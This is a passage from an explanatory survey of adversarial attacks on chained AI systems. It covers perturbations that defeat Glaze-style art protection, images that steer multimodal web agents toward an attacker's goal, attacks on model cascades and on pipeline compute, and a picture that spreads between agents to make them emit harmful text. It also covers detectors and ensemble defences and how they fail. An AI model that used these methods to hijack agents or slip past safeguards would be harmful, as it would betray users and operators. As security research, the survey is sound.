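Noise alone helped the forger a little, and noise followed by an upscaler removed most of the protection. The upscaler's makers had trained it to handle noisy images, so it removed much of the perturbation along with the noise. It did far worse after JPEG compression, because it magnified the compression artefacts. None of this required new software or access to the protection tools' code.

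The first row shows how much the result depends on training. Shan and colleagues' original results imply a figure of at most 10% for Glaze by this measure, but Hönig and colleagues got 26.5% by using a common fine-tuning program, without trying to get around the protection. The fine-tuning program that Shan and colleagues used also imitated unprotected art less well, possibly because it ran an older version of Stable Diffusion.

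Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable, on average, from mimicry of unprotected art. The upscaler's figures are 5 to 10 points short of that. A fourth option, choosing the best of four methods for each picture, scored 51% to 62% across the questions. But the raters' votes determined which picture was best, and there was only one attempt at mimicking the unprotected art, so this option would score above 50% even if all the methods were equally good.

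Results also varied by artist. After upscaling, raters preferred the quality of pictures based on Glaze-protected art 12% of the time for one artist and 56% for another, with the other artists within that range. The generator also imitated the lowest-scoring artist's style poorly from unprotected work. The raters were not professional artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. That may explain some of the difference from Shan and colleagues' results, although the public's judgment matters if the worry is that customers will accept imitations.

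Glaze's makers wrote in 2023 that future countermeasures might defeat it and leave previously protected art vulnerable. According to Hönig and colleagues, the makers responded to the new findings by releasing Glaze 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues had tried version 2.0 on one artist's work and found that the upscaling method still worked almost perfectly, but they report no such test of 2.1. Their main objection to 2.1 is that an update can't change pictures people have already downloaded.

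### Using Glaze and Nightshade together

The group behind Glaze also makes Nightshade, which attacks what a generator learns about a subject rather than about a style. For example, it might perturb pictures of dogs so that their features resemble those of cats. A model trained on enough of them is meant to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* says that Nightshade and Glaze interfere with each other somewhat, and advises artists to resize the image first, then run Nightshade, then Glaze. The Decoder's *Artists can now poison their AI foes with Nightshade* reported the same order when version 1.0 came out, adding that the developers were still testing how the tools interact and were working on a combined version. Scientific American describes an artist who follows this order on the recommendation of Ben Zhao, one of the makers.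 None of this measures how well the combination protects a picture. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* states that Nightshade's changes survive cropping, compression, noise and smoothing, but it gives no figures.

Some interference between Glaze and Nightshade is likely. The user guide says that Nightshade uses the same models as Glaze. Each tool moves a picture's features towards its own target, and the features can't match both, so the second tool may undo part of what the first one did.

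Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, made three versions of each of nine pictures: one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They ran every version through LightShed, a neural network that detects protective perturbations, reconstructs them and subtracts them from the picture. Inside LightShed, the pictures with both protections had nearly the same features as those with Glaze alone. Applying both tools also made the perturbation easier to detect.

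Martin and colleagues conclude that the tool applied last dominates. However, they tried only one order, so Glaze might dominate in either order. They also measured how a detector responds to the pictures, not how the pictures affect a generator. To test whether both protections survive, someone would have to train generators on pictures treated with each tool alone and with both tools in each order, then check how well the generators copy the style and draw the subject. The total visible change would have to be equal in every case, or a benefit from using both tools might come only from the larger perturbation.

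## What happens when the output of one fooled model feeds another?

The processing steps in the previous section were mostly fixed software, but many pipelines chain several models. A web agent may use one model to describe a picture and another to decide what to click. A traffic system may find the cars in a video frame and pass each one to a model that reads number plates. The attacker has to affect the final output, but the last model may never see the perturbed image.

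### How errors grow along a chain

A pipeline of n stages is a composition of functions:

F(x) = f_n( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … )

By the chain rule, a small perturbation δ of the input changes the final output by approximately

J_n … J₂ J₁ δ

where J_k is the matrix of first derivatives of stage k at the input it receives. The size of this change depends on how far each stage can stretch a difference. Stage k has Lipschitz constant L_k if its outputs for two inputs never differ by more than L_k times the difference between the inputs. Along a chain, the constants multiply:

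‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L_n … L₂ L₁ ‖δ‖

Three stages, each with a constant of 2, can enlarge a perturbation at most eightfold, while three with constants of 0.5 shrink it to an eighth of its size or less. *FlowForge* (2026), which predicts fluid flow in stages, multiplies constants in the same way to show that early errors die away when the later constants are below 1.

The bound can be very loose, because a perturbation reaches it only if every stage stretches the same direction. Suppose one stage multiplies changes in one direction by 10 and in another by 0.1, and the next stage does the reverse. Both have a constant of 10, so the bound allows a hundredfold increase, but the chain leaves every perturbation the same size.

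Stages can also add errors of their own. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) covers this with a recursion. If e_k is the error after stage k, and ε_k is the most that stage k can add by itself, then

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k e_(k−1)

If the input is correct and each stage doubles the error it receives and adds at most 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 after the first stage, 0.3 after the second and 0.7 after the third. If each stage halves the error it receives instead, the limits are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. In an attack, ε_k can be large for any stage that takes both the perturbed image and the previous stage's output as input.

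Repeating a stage multiplies its constant by itself. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) applies this to robot controllers that go from vision to reasoning to action. If the reasoning stage runs one block 12 times and each pass can stretch a change by a factor of 1.2, the stage can stretch it almost ninefold. In one controller, RD-VLA, the final layer shrinks every change to at most 9.1% of its size, which could undo an elevenfold increase. The growth in that model happens earlier, in the repeated layers. Designers can also limit growth by building networks with a known Lipschitz constant, the subject of the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

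### When one model passes words to the next

The Lipschitz bound helps little when a stage passes on a caption, a label or a chosen action. Suppose a classifier sends the next model only its top label, and "bicycle" leads "motorcycle" by 0.4. If a perturbation cuts the lead to 0.1, the next model still receives "bicycle", but if it cuts the lead to −0.1, the next model receives "motorcycle". The output has a derivative of zero almost everywhere but jumps at the boundary between labels, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

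A text interface therefore blocks small errors and turns larger ones into clean but false messages. The second model receives the same word, "motorcycle", whether the photograph showed a motorcycle or the first model was fooled. Training the second model to resist noisy images won't help, because the noise never reaches it. To detect the error, it needs other information, such as the picture itself or context that the false message doesn't fit.

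For these pipelines it is more useful to count how often the adversarial content gets through. Suppose there are three stages, and each would pass it on for 80% of inputs. If the stages block it independently, the content reaches the end for 0.8³, or about 51%, of inputs. If every stage passes it on for the same inputs, the figure is 80%. If no two stages block it on the same input, the figure falls to its minimum of 40%. An attacker who optimises against the whole pipeline is trying to get the content through every stage on the same inputs.

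Researchers can remove this ambiguity by measuring each stage only on the inputs that got through the earlier ones. If each of three stages then has a rate of 80%, the combined rate is always about 51%.

### Following an attack through a web agent

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces attacks through agents that use shopping, classifieds and forum sites. In each of its 200 tasks, the attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter one picture by up to 16/256 per pixel. The picture takes up less than 5% of what the agent sees. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as adding a particular item to the cart.

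They draw the agent as a graph, with its components as nodes and their outputs flowing along the connections. Each connection's weight is the highest success rate the attacker could reach if later components followed the content perfectly and the attacker interfered with nothing else. In their example, 80% of captions carry the attacker's goal, and the model choosing the actions follows those captions half the time. The connection into that model has a weight of 0.8 and the connection out has a weight of 0.4, so the model filters out half of the adversarial influence. A weight depends only on earlier components, so researchers can reuse it when they change later ones.

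The table shows the results for agents in which GPT-4o chose the actions.

| Agent and attack | Captions carrying the attacker's goal (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate captioning model, white-box attack on it | 92 | 31 |
| GPT-4o writes the captions, attack built on CLIP | 38 | 19 |
| No captions, attack built on CLIP | – | 10 |

In the first row, only about a third of the adversarial captions led to the attacker's goal. GPT-4o also received the screenshot, so it had some chance of detecting a wrong caption. The attack succeeded up to 67% of the time when the older GPT-4V chose the actions.

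Developers add captioning models because they make agents better at ordinary tasks. Here the captioner also made the agent easier to attack. However, the comparison with the last row does not isolate the effect of captions, because the attacker had the captioner's parameters but not GPT-4o's. When the attacker could put text directly on the page, the success rate was 40%, so perturbing an image was almost as effective as writing on the page when a captioner turned the perturbation into text.

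### Why an extra component can help or harm

Wu and colleagues then added a component that checks the agent's work. In one version, an evaluator reads the record of an attempt and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. If not, it writes advice and the agent tries once more. In the other, the agent proposes up to three actions and a value function scores them. The table gives attack success rates (%).

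| Component added | Agent without it | Component reads clean captions | Component reads attacked captions | Attack reaches only the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31 | 25 | 36 | 8 |
| Value function | 31 | 26 | 38 | 8 |

With clean captions, the agent's first attempt served the attacker in 31% of runs, and the evaluator accepted such an attempt in 18% of all runs. Second attempts added 7 percentage points. With attacked captions, the evaluator accepted harmful first attempts in 21% of all runs. It also rejected some harmless attempts and wrote advice that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal, and second attempts then added about 15 points.

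This is the three-stage example in practice. A checker with its own clean source of information tends to fail on different inputs from the agent, but one that reads the same false caption tends to fail on the same inputs and gives the attack another way to enter. The changes are fairly small (five percentage points is about ten of the 200 tasks), but both components show the same pattern.

Wu and colleagues used the reusable weights to bound how often an attack could succeed against one possible fix. They had GPT-4o caption every picture separately and replace any text that disagreed, which cut the success rate of the attack on the captioning model to near zero. But an attacker could instead target GPT-4o's own captions, which carried the attacker's goal 38% of the time in the earlier test. Attacks on the repaired agent could therefore succeed up to 38% of the time, though the agent that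 relied on such captions followed them only half the time.

### Cascades from cheap models to strong ones

In a cascade, a cheap language model answers first, and a decision module either accepts its answer or sends the query to a stronger, more expensive model. This saves money on easy queries, but if the module accepts a wrong answer, the stronger model never receives the query and can't correct the mistake.

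Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, compare a cascade's error rate with that of its last model working alone. The two can differ only on queries that stop early, so the difference is the sum, over all the earlier stages i, of

P(stop at i) × (error of model i − error of the last model)

where both errors are for the queries that stop at stage i. For example, suppose 60% of ordinary queries stop at the cheap model, which gets 10% of them wrong, while the strong model would get 5% wrong. The cascade's error rate is then 3 percentage points higher than the strong model's. If an attack makes 90% of queries stop there and raises the two error rates to 70% and 20%, the difference grows to 45 points.

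In the experiments, the attack appends a short string of tokens to each query. One part is meant to make the cheap model answer wrongly, and another to influence the decision module. The second part can accidentally restore the right answer, much as separately made image and text changes can cancel each other. The method therefore favours changes to the second part that preserve existing errors. The table shows accuracy (%) for one two-stage cascade.

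| Part | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cascade | 78.0 | 21.0 |
| Cheap model alone | 48.0 | 16.0 |
| Strong model alone | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| Decision module | 86.5 | 18.0 |

The strong model lost 13 points, while the cascade lost 57. Most of the extra loss came from the decision module, which accepted wrong answers that the strong model could often have corrected.

Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is weaker than its last model even without an attack. Their proof assumes that the last model is at least as accurate as each earlier model on the queries that model answers. That can't be true of the cascade in the table, which was slightly more accurate than its strong model before the attack. The cascade's vulnerability under attack doesn't depend on this argument.

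An attacker may instead want to waste money by sending as many queries as possible to the strong model. Sun and colleagues control this by choosing what share of the wrongly answered queries to send on. These are the results for classifying news headlines.

| Share of wrong answers sent on | Accuracy (%) | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.0 | 13.4 |
| 0% | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 50.0 | 18.3 |
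| 100% | 63.0 | 22.5 |

Lowering accuracy and raising cost are competing goals for an attacker, because a query that reaches the strong model costs more but is more likely to get a correct answer. Across nine datasets and 33 cascade designs, the largest relative drop in accuracy was 84.6% and the largest increase in token cost was 148.9%, but these occurred at opposite ends of the scale. An attacker can still do some of both, as the 60% row shows.

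The same strings also worked on cascades they were not built for. In a cascade of commercial models, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 76.0%, while the strong model alone still reached 87.0%.

### Steering a pipeline onto its most expensive path

The amount of computation a pipeline uses depends on where each item goes, because each stage uses a certain amount per item, multiplied by the number of items it receives. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic system that detects objects, then sends people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader. The plate reader needs 332 billion operations per car, and the face recogniser needs about 10 billion per person. A perturbation that creates 100 false car detections therefore wastes over 30 times as much computation as one that creates 100 false person detections.

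AESOP estimates how much an attack could increase the computation on each path, picks the path with the largest increase and builds a perturbation that sends items along it. Li and colleagues compared it with three attacks that only make the object detector produce more output. All the attacks used the same images and could change each pixel by at most 4%. The table shows the factor by which each attack increased computation and running time.

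| Pipeline | Computation, best detector attack | Computation, AESOP | Running time, AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 329 | 303 |
| Wildlife monitoring | 22 | 2,028 | 419 |
| Smart home | 7 | 870 | 2 |
| Expressway surveillance | 117 | 2,408 | 263 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 5 |

An attack can succeed completely against the first model and still achieve nothing at the end of the pipeline if the next stage discards what the attack produces. In the wildlife pipeline, only animals labelled as elephants go on to a computationally heavy classifier, so a large number of other detections adds little computation. One of the detector attacks left that pipeline's total computation slightly below normal, and the same attack cut computation by 27% in the smart-home pipeline.

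Running times rose much less, about twofold and fivefold, in the two pipelines that end in a large language model. That model accounts for most of the normal running time, and it receives a short summary whose length doesn't grow with the number of detections.

Li and colleagues ran versions of AESOP without the path-choosing step to isolate its effect. In the wildlife pipeline, removing the step weakened the attack only slightly, because the detector already tended to produce elephants. In the traffic pipeline, computation rose 412-fold without a chosen path, 336-fold when they forced the attack onto people, and 983-fold when it targeted cars. The traffic row in the main table appears to come from the run that targeted people, so it probably understates the attack. But targeting people slowed the system 305-fold, compared with 87-fold for cars, because the many small face-recognition jobs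 ran largely one after another.

These five pipelines used networks with untrained weights, so the exact multiples are hard to apply to real systems. Li and colleagues also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models, where the attack raised the number of plate-reading jobs from 6 to 9,315 and cut throughput from 0.578 images per second to 0.006. Limiting the queues between models restored the speed, but only by discarding 96.7% of the detections. The attack also worked without access to the target detector's gradients, though the increase in computation was much smaller, at 4 to 58 times.

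### Finding the stage that carries the damage

When several stages all receive the perturbed image, we can't tell from the final failure which stage caused it. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) separated the effects of the stages in a simulated robot by giving some of them clean images. The robot uses a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. Every five steps, a planner predicts and scores the outcomes of four possible actions and picks the best. The execution step then carries out the task using the camera image and further predictions.

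They ran one task 20 times in each condition, with a budget of 0.06.

| Condition | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 11 |
| Random noise of the same size | 8 |
| Attacked images in both steps | 0 |
| Attacked images in scoring only | 12 |
| Attacked images in execution only | 0 |

All the visible damage came through the execution step. The scoring attack could still have had a moderate effect, since 12 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 78%. The budget isn't ideal either, because random noise of that size may already have done some harm. Repeating the test at a budget of 0.01 would give a cleaner result, because the robot succeeded at that budget in 14 runs with random noise and one run under attack.

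Chen and colleagues wanted to show that systems that trust a world model's predictions are especially vulnerable to attack, but this experiment supports that only weakly. The execution step uses both the attacked camera image and the predictions made from it. Both routes share an image encoder, so attacking the image can't separate their effects.

Their tests on another robot model, LingBot-VA, show that the size of an intermediate error can be a poor predictor of the size of the final one. At a budget of 0.1, the attack changed the predicted future about 24 times as much as it changed the model's representation of the current frame. At 0.8, the ratio was only about 2. But even at 0.8, attacking the predictions lowered the robot's success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%. The robot kept receiving feedback from its surroundings as it moved, so it could correct earlier errors.

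Steering the predictions was also much harder than spoiling them, because steering has to reach one particular result, while almost any wrong prediction counts as spoiled. When Chen and colleagues tried to make the model predict a different scene, they moved the prediction about a fifth of the way there in the model's internal space, but the decoded pictures still showed the original scene. A verifier accepted none of the eight attempts. An attacker who needs a specific false message at the end of a pipeline faces the same difficulty at every stage.

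### How an image can spread between agents

So far, each model has passed on its own output. Agents that share files can also pass on the perturbed image itself, and an exact copy is as strong as the original. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied whether one universal perturbation could spread through a population of agents this way.

In each round of their simulation, the agents form random pairs. One agent retrieves a picture from its album and asks a question about it. The other answers and adds the picture to its own album. Albums have a fixed size, so old pictures eventually drop out. The attacked picture must be the one retrieved, whatever the agent plans to talk about, in order to spread, and it must also make both agents produce the attacker's chosen text to do harm. Gu and colleagues optimised one picture for all of these goals together, using 512 recorded conversations.

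Let c_t be the share of agents carrying the picture in round t, β the chance that a carrier asking a question passes it to a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. A pair has a carrier asking and a clean agent answering with probability c_t(1 − c_t). There is one pair for every two agents, so

c_(t+1) = (1 − γ) c_t + ½ β c_t (1 − c_t)

When carriers are rare, their number grows by a factor of about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. The picture therefore spreads if β > 2γ and dies out otherwise. If it spreads, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the number of carriers grows by about 30% a round at first and levels off at 75% of the agents.

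The growth is exponential, so the time needed rises only with the logarithm of the population. If carriers always pass the picture on and never lose it, their number grows by half each round, and a population 1,000 times larger takes about 17 more rounds. Gu and colleagues give 14 because they use a continuous approximation. The recurrence also leaves out chance, which matters at the start, when a single carrier might lose the picture before passing it on.

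In simulations with 256 agents and varied conversations, a perturbation of 8/255 led about 82% of the agents to produce the harmful text by round 16 and 98% by round 24. Shrinking each agent's album from ten pictures to two makes agents lose the perturbed picture sooner. In a similar test, this cut the share of agents producing the text at round 16 from 85% to 44%, but it only delayed the spread.

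In the largest simulation, the picture reached almost all of the one million agents within 32 rounds. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started that run with the picture in 1,024 albums instead of one. By the arithmetic above, starting from a single agent would have taken about 17 more rounds even in the ideal case.

All the agents in that run used the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and retrieved pictures with the same CLIP encoder. They differed only in their assigned personalities, albums and conversations. A million infected agents are therefore very strong evidence that the perturbation works across conversations, but they don't show whether it transfers to other models.

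Gu and colleagues also tested a mixed population of agents, half running LLaVA-1.5 and half running InstructBLIP, and the picture again reached almost every agent. But they had built the picture with white-box access to both models, so the result doesn't show that a picture would spread to agents running a model the attacker has never seen.

Some of their failed attacks suggest that a mixture of language models might stop the harm without stopping the spread. In these, the picture kept moving from album to album, but the agents carrying it rarely produced the exact harmful text. Retrieval depends heavily on the shared CLIP encoder, so varying the encoder might do more to slow the spread. If the picture fools the encoders of only a share s of the agents, and the rest never retrieve it, the condition for spreading becomes βs > 2γ. With the values used earlier, the picture would still spread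 among the vulnerable agents if they made up more than a quarter of the population.

### A defence against infectious images

Given the threshold, defenders can make the picture less likely to pass between agents or make agents lose it sooner. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) try to do both in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. Before talking to other agents, each agent simulates short conversations between several invented personas. In a clean agent, different personas retrieve different pictures and say different things. If they keep retrieving the same picture and producing similar text, the agent treats itself as infected. It then deletes the newest picture or searches its album by repeatedly splitting it in half.

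They tested this with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, over 64 rounds. Without a defence, every agent became infected at some point. With the defence, at most 5.47% did, or seven agents, counting any of the original four. In most settings the figure was zero, because the infected agents removed the picture before the first conversation.

An earlier defence, Cowpox, spreads a harmless picture that agents prefer to retrieve. In one test, 94.5% of agents under Cowpox became infected at some point, but only 7.0% were infected in round 24, so Cowpox was more useful than it would seem from the cumulative figure alone. Ma and colleagues also object that Cowpox makes the agents' conversations more alike, since they all end up retrieving the same picture.

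Ma and colleagues' own defence roughly doubled the running time and wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of clean agents. In a separate test, the clean-up step removed 97.7% of the attacked pictures but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones. The detection results call for some caution because they describe a population with 70% of agents infected, while their precision and accuracy figures fit one with 30%.

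The defence also depends on the picture dominating retrieval. An attacker might evade the defence with a picture that agents retrieve less often, but that picture would also spread more slowly, and β would still have to stay above 2γ.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL as well as LLaVA-1.5, and report no infections with any of the four under their defence, Cowpox. However, the results for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP match each other to two decimal places in every column, both with and without Cowpox. This is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error, so the evidence for at least one of them is uncertain. All agents in each population also ran the same model, so these tests show that the defence works on several models, but not how it would perform when agents running different models exchange pictures.

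## Does combining models or defences stop combined attacks?

If agents run different models, a picture that fools some may not fool the rest. Developers similarly combine several models or defences within a single system, hoping that an attack that beats one will fail against another.

Suppose an attack must beat two defences, and each fails on 20% of attacked images. If the failures are independent, both defences fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of images. If they always fail on the same images, the figure is 20%. More generally, for failure rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ, the joint rate is

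p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

which here equals 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.5 triples the rate to 12%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, applied this formula to seven safeguards for language models and could not show that any two failed independently.

If ensemble members failed independently, a majority vote would also be hard to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of an attack fooling the majority would then fall exponentially as the ensemble grows. If each member failed on 20% of images, a majority vote would fail on 5.8% of images with five members and 1.2% with eleven.

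These calculations treat the attacked images as fixed, but an attacker who knows about both defences can search for perturbations that defeat them together. The joint rate can then exceed even 20% if that figure came from an attack that ignored the defences.

Fooling several models at once does take a larger perturbation. Suppose k models are linear near the image, a perturbation of length 1 is enough to fool any one of them, and any two of their gradients have cosine c. The shortest perturbation that fools all k has length

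√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

To fool two models, a perturbation must be 1.03 times as long as for one model at c = 0.9, 1.41 times as long at c = 0 and twice as long at c = −0.5. At c = −1, no perturbation fools both. Unrelated gradients therefore give only modest protection. With ten models whose gradients are perpendicular, the attacker needs a perturbation 3.2 times as long, whereas if the ten models each failed independently 20% of the time, all of them would fail together only about once in ten million attempts.

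### Ensembles of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. It looked for the smallest perturbation that beat each defence, measured by Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The first, feature squeezing, has two components. One reduces the number of colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few. The system classifies the original and both squeezed versions, and rejects the image if the results differ too much. Its reported detection accuracy was 99.74% against attacks not designed to evade it. The table shows the average length of the perturbations that beat it.

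| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with rejection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combined defence required perturbations 23.3% longer than fooling its stronger component alone. On CIFAR-10, it required shorter ones. This is odd, because a perturbation that gets past the combined defence will nearly always fool the classifier on the colour-reduced image too. The attack on colour reduction alone was probably not finding the smallest perturbations. Rounding colours removes the gradient, so the attack had to optimise the unrounded image and check whether the rounded one was also misclassified.

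The second defence used 21 MNIST classifiers, one trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists trained on subsets of the digits. Perturbations that made every relevant classifier agree confidently on a wrong digit chosen by the attacker were only 6% larger than those that fooled a single classifier with similar confidence.

The third defence combined three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and it rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, beating all three took an average perturbation length of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed against an undefended network. This comparison doesn't show how much the combination added to the best single detector.

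He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences isn't enough to make a strong one, since attacks succeeded with small perturbations in every case. They suggest shared weaknesses as one reason. Perturbations built against either of the two stronger detectors got past the other 43% or 51% of the time, and past the weakest detector more than 90% of the time. But the joint attack didn't depend on perturbations transferring between detectors. It worked against all three at once, even though about half the perturbations built for one strong detector failed against the other.

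The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions hid useful gradients from standard attacks. Using attacks adapted to the defence, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

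### Training components to differ

If separately designed components share too many weaknesses, developers can train them to differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) penalises members whose loss gradients point the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) instead trains members to give different probabilities to wrong labels, and reports that perturbations then transferred less well between members. The first method was meant to stop transfer attacks, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can inspect the ensemble.

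Dissimilar gradients at the original image may not be enough either, because the gradients can change as the perturbation grows. *TRS* (2021) therefore trains models to have smooth losses as well as dissimilar gradients.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, apply the idea to filters instead of whole models. They put four small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier and use one at random for each input. They define the gradient consensus between filters i and j as

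Γ = ( gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) )²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image when it passes through filter i. This is the squared cosine between the two gradients, so it runs from 0 to 1. Training penalises similar squared cosines, which it estimates using random directions, while keeping the classifier accurate on clean images and on perturbations built without the filters.

In their theory, the chance of a perturbation transferring from one filter to another is at most proportional to Γ. The proof is only a sketch, and its last step doesn't follow. To first order, the loss gained on the second filter is proportional to the cosine between the gradients, but Γ uses the square, which is ten times smaller at a cosine of 0.1. Squaring also counts opposite gradients as full consensus, although these are the hardest for one perturbation to exploit together.

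Low consensus at a single point doesn't prevent transfer either. The ImageNet networks that Yang and colleagues tested had a consensus of about 0.00004, yet perturbations built on a few of them usually fooled the others.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. The adaptive attacker knows about the filters and averages gradients over several random choices of filter.

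| Training | ResNet-v2, filters ignored | ResNet-v2, adaptive | ViT-B/16, filters ignored | ViT-B/16, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two divergence penalties | 75.7 | 3.7 | 76.1 | 8.5 |
| With both penalties | 76.2 | 53.8 | 74.7 | 56.7 |

The penalties made almost no difference against an attacker who ignored the filters, but they added about 50 points against one who took them into account. Perturbations built on one ViT-B/16 filter transferred poorly to the others, leaving their accuracy at 71% to 77%, compared with 80.5% on clean images. Transfer was considerably stronger for Inception-v3, where accuracy fell from 81.0% on clean images to between 42.5% and 64.2%.

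Accuracy falls sharply as the attacker averages over more random draws per step. The attacks in the table used five. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, accuracy was 57.6% with five draws, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. At 8/255, it fell from 37.5% with five draws to 18.5% with twenty. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could instead use each of them once per step. This gives the exact average with fewer gradient calculations than five draws, so accuracy against a well-designed attack could be lower still.

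An attack can also fail because the gradients it follows are misleading, even though a harmful perturbation exists. This problem is called gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a strong version of it in networks with a trainable front end and a skip connection, a design similar to DRIFT's filters.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for masking by comparing the slope that the gradient predicts along random directions with the slope they measured. They describe the median errors of about 0.005 to 0.008 as small, but these are at least as large as the typical slope along a random direction. That slope is only about 0.004, because the median gradient has a length of 1.67 spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image. Some of the error may come from an approximation they used for the filters' gradients, but the check can't rule out masking.

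### Robust models can share weaknesses

Making each component robust can also make the components more alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. For each network, they mapped which pixel values raise the loss when increased, which raise it when decreased, and which barely affect it. The maps of the adversarially trained networks overlapped, even across architectures, while those of the ordinary networks had almost nothing in common.

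Perturbations also transferred more easily among the robust networks, relative to the success rate of direct attacks. At a budget of 4/255, a plain PGD attack built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time but fooled the other three ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time. Among the adversarially trained networks, transfer averaged 5.8%. Even perturbations built on the target itself fooled these networks only 14% to 42% of the time, and transferred perturbations reached about 18% of that direct success rate on average. An attack designed specifically for transfer averaged 5.9%, about the same as PGD, which supports the view that the similarity of the networks matters more here than the sophistication of the attack.

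The paper's subtitle is "One Breach Exposes the Family", which is too strong for these classifiers, since about 94% of transferred attacks failed. It fits purifiers much better. A purifier tries to remove perturbations from an image before a classifier receives it. Wang and colleagues tested eight, based on smoothing, JPEG compression or diffusion models. Perturbations that ignored the purifiers succeeded 16.5% of the time on average. Those built through a ninth purifier succeeded 79.5% of the time, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. (The published average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier.)

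How different the purifiers looked depended on which one the attacker used as a surrogate. Perturbations built through a simple averaging filter got past four of the five diffusion purifiers only 7% to 13% of the time, so a test with that surrogate alone would have made averaging and diffusion purifiers look very different. However, every purifier fed the same ordinary ResNet-50, so the results don't show what would happen if the classifiers differed too. Wang and colleagues also didn't test transfer between purifiers and adversarially trained networks, the most important comparison for a system that combines the two.

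Mixing robust and ordinary models adds variety but can add a weak point. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested an ensemble that blends the outputs of one robust and one ordinary network. It had the second-highest robust accuracy against AutoAttack among the study's nine defended models, but seven black-box attacks, which work without the target's parameters or gradients, fooled it more often than they fooled networks with basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made the ensemble vulnerable, because most transfer attacks use ordinary networks as surrogates.

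Attackers can use robust surrogates too. These raised one attack's success rate against the top-ranked model from 0.5% to 8.2%, but they lowered success against an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. A surrogate that works well against one kind of network therefore works poorly against the other, which might help a system that accepts an answer only when both kinds agree. A system that blends their outputs loses some of that advantage, because an attack can change the blended answer by fooling the ordinary network badly enough.

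### Comparing the image with the text

A defence can also get several predictions from one model. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proposes FlowGuard, a detector for models that take both an image and text. It runs the model on the text alone, the image alone and the two together, then compares the probabilities for the first word of the answer. With ordinary inputs, the text-only and image-only predictions are usually compatible, and combining the inputs makes the model more certain. FlowGuard learns this pattern from harmless examples and blocks inputs that depart from it.

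In one test, Yeon and colleagues altered an image and a text prompt to push the model towards the same harmful response. They optimised each change separately, with the other input left clean, and then paired them. The combined attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without the detector and 11.2% with it. Against an attack that optimised the image and text jointly, FlowGuard lowered the success rate from 96.0% to 8.7%. It wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless inputs.

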